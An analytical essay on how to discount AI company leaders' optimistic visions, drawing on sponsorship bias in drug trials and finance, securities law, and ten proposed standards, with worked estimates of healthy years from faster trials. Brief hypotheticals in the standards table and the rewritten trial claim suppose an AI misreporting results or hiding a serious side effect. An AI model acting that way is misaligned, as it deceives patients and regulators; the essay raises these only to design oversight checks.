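The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments.

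A sponsor can get a better result without faking anything. In 2006 Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that tested newer schizophrenia drugs against each other. In 90% of the trials paid for by a manufacturer, the sponsor's drug came out ahead, so drug A beat drug B in one company's trials and lost to it in another's. A company can give the rival drug at an unsuitable dose, or measure the symptom that its own drug treats best. Someone writing a positive vision can similarly focus on cancer, where AI looks promising, and say little about who will own the machines, and checking every sentence for errors wouldn't reveal the imbalance.

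The effect in finance is about as large. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that had recently gone public. Banks that had managed the share sale issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than other brokers did. Share prices rose by 2.7% on average when such a bank recommended buying, compared with 4.4% when an unconnected broker did. Investors therefore discounted the banks' advice by about two-fifths, but this was too little, because the shares the banks recommended did worse afterwards.

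An example shows how to apply a discount. Suppose half of all new drugs work. An independent study gives a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A sponsored study gives one for 90% of the drugs that work and 37% of those that don't. (These figures are invented, but they make favourable results 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies, as in the Cochrane review.)

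| What the reader learns | Chance that the drug works |
|---|---|
| An independent study was favourable | 80% |
| A sponsored study was favourable | 71% |
| An independent study was unfavourable | 20% |
| A sponsored study was unfavourable | 14% |

A favourable sponsored study raises the chance that the drug works from 50% to 71%, so a reader who ignored it would lose useful evidence. It would be uninformative only if the sponsor got favourable results just as often for drugs that don't work as for drugs that do.

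The head of an AI company will probably praise AI whether or not it is about to cure cancer, so readers learn little from the praise alone. But they can check an essay's arguments without trusting its author. Whether Amodei's reasoning about the length of clinical trials is sound, for example, doesn't depend on his interests. His interests matter most where readers have to take his word, such as on what Anthropic's unreleased models can do.

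Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI's abilities, which is the closest available measure of how much to discount executives' claims. A reader who dismissed the executives because they owned shares would have made worse predictions than one who believed them and allowed some extra time. But that record covers what AI can do, and financial interests could do much more to distort promises about who will benefit.

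### When people speak against their interests

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, and the last row of the table shows why. When a manufacturer's own study finds that its drug failed, that is stronger evidence against the drug than the same finding from an independent study, because the manufacturer had an interest in finding that the drug worked. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found a similar pattern among stock analysts. Over about seven years, independent research firms' "buy" recommendations did better than investment banks' by almost 8 percentage points a year, but the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations did better by about 4.5 points.

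It's often unclear whether a statement about AI goes against the speaker's interest. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. That estimate could frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also makes his company look honest and signals to investors that the technology is immensely powerful.

Anthropic's warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence than it looks, because warning investors about a danger makes a company harder to sue if the danger becomes real. Nolan found the filing's warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought the same filing greatly downplayed the danger. They were probably making different comparisons. The warnings are extraordinary next to those of a normal company, but "could pose" is a mild way to describe a risk the chief executive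 puts at 10% or more.

Actions that hurt a company's interests are better evidence of what its leaders believe. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic may have gained admirers, but it lost a major customer. That loss makes Amodei's stated fear of AI-powered surveillance more believable than another essay about it would.

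His call for the industry to slow down is harder to judge, because a company near the front loses little if everyone slows down together and might even keep its lead for longer. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company but won't do the rest unless the whole industry does. This may be reasonable, since a careful company that slowed down alone could lose its lead to a careless one. But the call isn't evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss for the sake of safety.

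Amodei's essay on benefits contains similar concessions. He had no commercial reason to write that AI won't naturally favour democracy, or that fair distribution will take a huge effort. If his promises and doubts were equally well argued, readers would have good reason to give the doubts more weight.

### What securities law asks of a vision

Investors can discount a company's claims, and American law also lets them sue over some false ones. Companies don't have to predict the future, but a company that sells shares must not mislead buyers about anything important. If its filing does, buyers can sue even if nobody meant to deceive them. An opinion that turns out to be wrong isn't normally illegal, but it can be if the speaker didn't believe it or misled people by leaving out facts.

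Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that listed companies routinely publish forecasts and that shareholders often sue when the forecasts don't come true. Companies therefore want the protection of a "safe harbour", which since 1995 has shielded some forecasts from private lawsuits, mainly when the company labels them as forecasts and adds specific warnings about what could go wrong.

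The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits the safe harbour to companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and certain people who speak for them. It also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Rose notes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA’s Safe Harbor* that companies therefore don't share their projections in these offerings. A company can still argue in court that its warnings were clear enough to make a forecast harmless, but that is riskier than relying on the statute.

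Legal risk affects where people publish good and bad news about AI. A prospectus needs a long list of dangers, and the list in Anthropic's takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Any detailed promise in a prospectus would be a legal risk, so the detailed promises appear in essays, where investors have much less chance of suing successfully.

The rules against fraud can apply to anything a chief executive publishes, including an essay on a personal website, if it misleads people who trade in the company's shares, even when the company is private. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in 2024 and didn't file regular reports, so the safe harbour didn't protect Altman's or Amodei's essay. They hardly needed it, because a shareholder would have to show that a guess about human lifespans was false or insincere, and that a sensible investor would have relied on it. Courts usually dismiss vague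 optimism as sales talk, and Amodei hedged his more specific claims.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the safe harbour could cover a forecast he published on the company's behalf with suitable warnings. The law is mostly meant for forecasts of things like revenue and statements of a company's plans, so it would fit a prediction about sales of AI to hospitals better than one about the end of cancer.

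Separate rules limit what a company may publish just before it offers shares, to keep it from using publicity to stir up demand. An essay published two years earlier that mentioned no offering wouldn't break them. These rules may soon loosen. According to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May that he would welcome changes because companies communicate very differently than they did when the SEC last revised the rules over twenty years ago. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to allow more everyday communication around an offering. If the SEC adopts it, executives could have more freedom to publish hopeful essays just when their companies have the most to gain from them.

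All of these rules protect investors. A patient who put off treatment because an executive promised a cure couldn't sue under them, nor could a worker who turned down retraining because an essay promised everyone an income. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Barkett wants settings in which AI companies must present their interests as interests and answer to other people on equal terms. A prospectus for the public could partly do this by putting a company's promises next to what it would earn if people believed them. But investors can rely on a prospectus partly because they can sue over it, and somebody would have to decide who could sue over a promise made to humanity.

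## Standards for specifying a good outcome

Nobody can sue to enforce a promise made to humanity, but readers can ask its author for enough detail to check it. The table lists ten things to ask for, each with a test that needs no inside knowledge and an example of how a text could fail it.

| Standard | A test for an outsider | A way to fail | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and scope | Write down when to check the claim, and for which people | "AI will soon transform medicine" | Scenario planning |
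| Measurable outcome and today's baseline | Look up the present figure in a source the author doesn't control | "People will be far healthier" | Scenario planning |
| Who gains and who loses | Name a group that ends up worse off | Average income doubles and the poorest half get nothing | Utopian studies |
| Causal path and slowest step | Double the length of the slowest step and see what happens to the date | A cure reaches patients a week after an AI designs it | Scenario planning |
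| Assumptions about AI alignment and control | Suppose the AI reports false results, and ask who would notice | "Once AI is safe, the rest follows" | Added here |
| Who holds power and how others can remove them | Find the procedure, and somebody able to use it | A wise council whose term never ends | Added here |
| Remaining conflicts and costs | Find a dispute that two decent people in this world would still have | Everybody agrees | Utopian studies |
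| Room for people who want to live otherwise | Follow one person who refuses, and see what they lose | Anyone may refuse the AI doctor, but no other doctors are left | Utopian studies |
| Signs of failure | Find an early observation that would make the author give up | Every delay proves that success is close | Scenario planning |
| The author's stakes | Ask what the author gains if readers believe it | An essay on AI medicine by someone with undisclosed shares in it | Added here |

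The list overlaps with Wiek and Iwaniec's criteria and with Wright's three tests. It leaves out whether a vision inspires people, because nobody can find that out by reading the vision.

### Why ask for these

A promise without a date can't be shown to have failed, because its author can always reply that the time hasn't come. It is just as hard to check a promise that has no starting figure, and for much of the world there is no good figure. According to the World Health Organization's news release *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), about 61 million people died in 2023, but only about a fifth of those deaths had a useful record of the cause. Anyone who promises to cut cancer deaths worldwide by 95% is therefore starting from an estimate. One way to avoid this problem is to limit the promise to a place that keeps good records.

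Averages can hide people who end up worse off. WHO also reports that in 2022, 1.6 billion people either fell into poverty because of out-of-pocket health costs or were already poor and paid such costs. A new cure could improve average health and still add to that number if patients have to buy it. Who pays is usually among the things that Levitas's archaeological mode uncovers.

Many authors also leave out how their good future comes about. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts such visions into five rough clusters and finds that they tend to lack a theory of transition. They omit the period when AI can already do much of the research on AI, institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and somebody could still seize power. The slowest step matters most because it limits how much the other improvements can help.

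The survey also suggests that people's favourite futures depend heavily on what they fear. Somebody who fears extreme misuse of AI will accept more concentrated power, while somebody who fears a permanent mistake will want power spread out. So if an author doesn't say how controllable they assume AI to be, readers can't tell why the vision puts anyone in charge. Popper thought that politics should replace the question "Who should rule?" with the question of how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. With advanced AI, that question applies to the systems as well as the people who own them.

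Even in a very rich world, two groups may claim the same holy site, and a lottery would settle the dispute only if both trusted whoever ran it. People who dislike the result could leave, as in Nozick's framework, but somebody has to stop communities from keeping their members in. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that nobody can leave that enforcer's reach. An author who promises a right to leave therefore has to return to the question of power and say who would enforce that right.

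Scenario planners pick signposts, which are events that would show early which of their scenarios is happening. A vision needs signposts too, because by the time it fails, the people carrying it out will have worked on it for years and will want to explain the failure away. Authors should also declare any stake they have in the vision, as drug researchers should, because a sponsor can bias a study that contains no false statements.

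### Faster trials and healthy years

In a July 2026 sketch of life after advanced AI, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind suggests that faster clinical trials would give people more healthy years, which almost everyone would welcome. The claim needs figures before anyone can check it, and several of those figures are discouraging.

The median length of clinical development reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an Applied Clinical Trials article by an IQVIA executive, gives 8.9 years for 2024, so development has recently slowed. Finding enough patients for a trial took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and the article describes this as the best opportunity to save time. If each of a drug's three phases takes that long to fill, recruitment takes about four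 of the ten years. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells help with all of these problems, so it has some interest in drawing attention to them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, is trying to speed up their development. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), it tells companies that they can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first human trial requires. In September it launched a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). But both measures shorten the wait before a drug's first human trial, and the ten years start with that trial.

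Most drugs also fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that got through each stage between 2014 and 2023: 47% in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 28% in Phase II, 55% in Phase III and 92% at the regulator. The chance that a drug entering Phase I wins approval is

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 6.7%.

AI may already be helping with the first of these. Roland (2026) reports in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I. Using that figure in the formula raises the chance of approval to 10.6%. But in Phase II, where most drugs fail, the AI-enabled drugs did no better than their peers. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* relays one explanation, that most AI-derived drugs so far act on biology scientists already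 understand well. This makes the drugs less likely to be unsafe, but not more likely to work.

Faster regulation won't fix this. Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of a company that uses AI in clinical trials, said that regulatory speed "does not necessarily equate to scientific success" (Bilodeau 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*). Approval doesn't guarantee much benefit either. Of 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011, only 49% made a list of the top 3,000 within ten years, according to *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*. The list reflects sales, which puts drugs for rare diseases at a disadvantage, but rare diseases are unlikely to explain all of the missing drugs.

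Another measure is healthy life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in full health, with a deduction for years of illness or disability. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap*, put it at 63.1 years worldwide in 2023, out of a total life expectancy of 73.8. Since 1990 the unhealthy part of the average life has grown from 8.8 years to 10.7, because medicine has been better at preventing death than at keeping people healthy. The main causes include back pain, depression, anxiety, hearing loss and falls, most of which a drug that keeps cancer patients alive would not treat.

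A promise about the United States is more manageable, since one agency approves its drugs, but the country's record is worse. *Chronic Disease and Disability in the United States* reports that healthy life expectancy rose from 63.5 years in 1990 to 64.5 in 2023. Total life expectancy rose by three years over the same period.

### How much four years would be worth

Suppose that drugs entering trials from 2030 onward finish them in six years instead of ten, and that each year's new drugs add 0.05 healthy years, or about 18 days, to the average American life. The 0.05 figure is generous, because healthy life expectancy in the United States rose by only 0.03 years per year from all causes combined. It is plausible only if drugs added more than 0.03 years and things like overdoses and obesity offset part of the gain.

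To reach patients by the end of 2045, a drug must enter trials by 2035 if they take ten years, but can enter as late as 2039 if they take six. The shorter trials therefore give patients in 2045 four extra batches of drugs, which add 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 healthy years. The table also shows what happens if AI doubles the number of useful drugs in each batch from 2030 on.

| Healthy years gained by the end of 2045 | Trials take 10 years | Trials take 6 years |
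|---|---|---|
| As many useful drugs as now | 0 | 0.2 |
| Twice as many from 2030 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

So faster trials alone would give the average American about ten weeks (0.2 years). That gain would double to 0.4 years if there were twice as many good drugs to test. The improvement in Phase I isn't enough to double the approval rate. Even with 75% of drugs passing that phase, Phase II success would have to rise from 28% to about 35%, and AI hasn't yet changed it.

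A gain of 0.2 years is also too small to see in national statistics. American healthy life expectancy fell by 0.9 years between 2019 and 2023, largely because of COVID. Even expert estimates of the world's life expectancy differ by more than 0.2 years. *Public health round-up* gives WHO's estimate for 2023 as 73.3 years, half a year below Hay and colleagues' estimate. Testing the promise therefore requires following the patients who take the drugs.

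Here is the claim rewritten to meet all ten standards, in the order they appear in the first table. The plan is invented, and none of it is Krier's.

> By the end of 2045, shorter trials will have added 0.2 healthy years (assumed) to the average American life, beyond what ten-year trials would have delivered. Healthy life expectancy was 64.5 years in 2023. Researchers will measure the gain by following patients who take the new drugs. People with cancer and infections will gain most, because those drugs show their effects quickly, and people with osteoporosis will gain little. Some patients will suffer side effects that a longer trial would have caught. West Virginians, who have 59.9 healthy years, must gain at least as much as Hawaiians, who have 67.5. From 2030 (assumed), AI will search medical records for suitable patients and prepare each trial while the previous one is still running,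 which will cut development from 10 years to 6 (assumed). Finding patients is the slowest step. If it takes as long as it does now, development will take 8 years (assumed) and the gain will be 0.1 years. This assumes the AI reports results honestly. Statisticians whom the drug company doesn't pay will check the raw data, and if a system hides a serious side effect, the FDA will stop every trial that uses it. The FDA decides which drugs pass, but the president can dismiss its commissioner and courts can overturn its decisions. The shorter route closes to new drugs in 2040 unless Congress renews it. People will still argue about prices and how much risk to accept for speed. The extra checks will cost taxpayers $2 billion a year (assumed). Nobody has to join a trial or let an AI search their records, and refusing won't affect their care or their premiums. Patients who prefer older drugs can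 keep them. Congress should end the plan early as a failure if recruitment still takes more than 12 months in 2034 (assumed; it took 16.3 in 2025), or if most trial programmes that began in 2030 are still running in 2038. The author works for Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, also owns the drug-design firm Isomorphic Labs and would profit if regulators trusted AI more.

Ten weeks is probably less than most people imagine when they read "more healthy years", but it would add up to 68 million healthy years if all 340 million or so Americans gained that much. Readers can also see from this estimate that the gain depends mostly on how good the drugs are, and less on how fast the trials run.

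The paragraph on power is the one least likely to work as written in Washington. The FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer both left in 2026, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes a specialist in AI and regulation who finds it unclear who now leads the agency's AI work. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics want the agency to set up a governance structure for its proposed trial pilot, with specific metrics and goals. These requests are much the same as the standards.

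### Three published texts

It would be unfair to judge every text as a plan, because not every author was trying to write one. Amodei set out to make educated guesses about a world where everything goes right. MacAskill's essay for Forethought explains a single concept and leaves the concrete version for later. The third text, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), is a research agenda that Krier wrote with 15 colleagues, separate from Krier's July sketch. It calls for AI that actively helps people to live well and also avoids harm.

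| Standard | Amodei's essay | MacAskill's viatopia | *Positive Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and scope | Met: five to ten years from a defined start | Outside its aim | Partly: about AI systems and their users, without a date |
| Outcome and baseline | Partly: exact on cancer and lifespan, vague on meaning | Not met: a precise threshold that nobody can measure | Partly: names parts of a good life that researchers measure, leaves targets for later |
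| Gains and losses | Partly: guesses what reaches poor countries, says little about losers | Not met: nothing on who owns what | Outside its aim |
| Path and slowest step | Partly: strong on biology, thin on politics | Outside its aim: left for later essays | Partly: suggests methods for each stage of building an AI |
| Alignment and control | Partly: states the assumption, not how to meet it | Partly: wants very low risk, not how to get it | Met: an AI has to be safe to count |
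| Power and removal | Not met: no way to remove whoever controls the AI | Not met: wants lasting structures, not who runs them | Partly: wants many centres of oversight, with audits |
| Conflicts and costs | Partly: admits that incomes are an open problem | Partly: sees that speed and safety conflict, doesn't rank them | Partly: accepts that parts of a good life compete |
| Room to live otherwise | Partly: rejects coercion, but treats opting out as a problem | Met: keeps many futures open | Met: users may choose an AI that just follows instructions |
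| Signs of failure | Not met: expects mistakes, names none that would change his mind | Not met: no sign that a society has left the track | Partly: proposes tests for AI, not for the society using it |
| Author's stakes | Partly: raises the worry about propaganda, not the money | Partly: names the organisation, not its funders | Partly: prints the authors' employers, three AI companies among them |

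MacAskill's essay gives neither dates nor signs of failure, and the missing signs are the more serious weakness. The concept of viatopia depends on a society being *on track*, so it is hard to use without a way to tell when a society has gone off track. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* separates visions that specify a destination from those that specify a process for finding one, and viatopia is a process. A process can also be measured, for example by how long a society takes to drop a policy once the evidence is against it. Governments took decades to ban leaded petrol after doctors had shown that lead harms children, and a viatopia should respond faster.

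Amodei's essay scores lowest on the distribution of power. Its purpose doesn't excuse this, because peace and government are one of its five subjects, and he could have fixed the problem in a paragraph. The research agenda does better on this standard, partly because it's easier to spread power over chatbots than over armies.

### Whether the standards favour technocrats

A critic could object that this list favors outcomes that are easy to measure, such as health. Healthy years of life have a baseline and a unit, but freedom, friendship and a sense of purpose don't obviously have either. An author who wants to meet the standards would therefore leave out these other goods, and a government that funds only checkable visions would get a healthy population without the things that make life worth living.

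This point has some merit. Laukkonen and colleagues point to psychology, where researchers spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness and then found that their measures of illness couldn't show what a good life was. The rewritten claim about trials has the same gap, since it leaves out what people would do with their ten weeks.

Several of the standards protect freedom without requiring a number. A reader can check whether people may refuse an AI's help, what they lose by refusing, and whether they can remove whoever is in charge. A promise such as "no employer may dismiss a worker for switching off AI monitoring" is easier to check than most promises about health.

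Meaning is harder to set a target for, and a target might be worse than none. Researchers measure meaning by asking people about their purpose in life and their relationships. An AI with the job of raising people's sense of purpose could do it by nudging them towards whichever way of life scores best. Laukkonen and colleagues see this danger and distinguish "consented guidance", where a person asks an AI to help with their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else picks the goals. An author who cares about meaning would do better to promise the conditions for it, such as free time and the right to say no, and let people find meaning for themselves.

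Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* would fail nearly every test in the first table, and so would most religious accounts of heaven. They can still be valuable, because the standards are for judging claims that something will happen and can't be used to decide what is worth wanting.

### Whether a readable text could meet them

The rewritten claim about trials is about 400 words long. At that length, an essay as long as Amodei's would have room for at least 25 claims, more than his argument needs. If changing a detail wouldn't affect the conclusion, the author can leave it as an illustration instead of rewriting it this way.

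Claims affect one another, so checking 25 claims for consistency means checking 300 pairs. Amodei expects better health to make America's pensions and public health insurance much easier to pay for, because there would be more people of working age for each retired person. But he also expects the economy to eventually have little use for human work, in which case having more people of working age wouldn't bring in more payroll tax. Each claim sounds reasonable on its own, and the two are far apart in the essay, so readers can easily miss the conflict.

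The objection is right about whole societies. Nobody could write out every pair of claims about a society and keep a reader, and an author who tried would produce something like a longer version of the Soviet plans that Alexander describes. But the objection is wrong about single claims, because an author could specify the three or four that matter most, check the pairs between them in an afternoon (three pairs for three claims, six for four), and put the calculations in an appendix for readers who want to dispute them.
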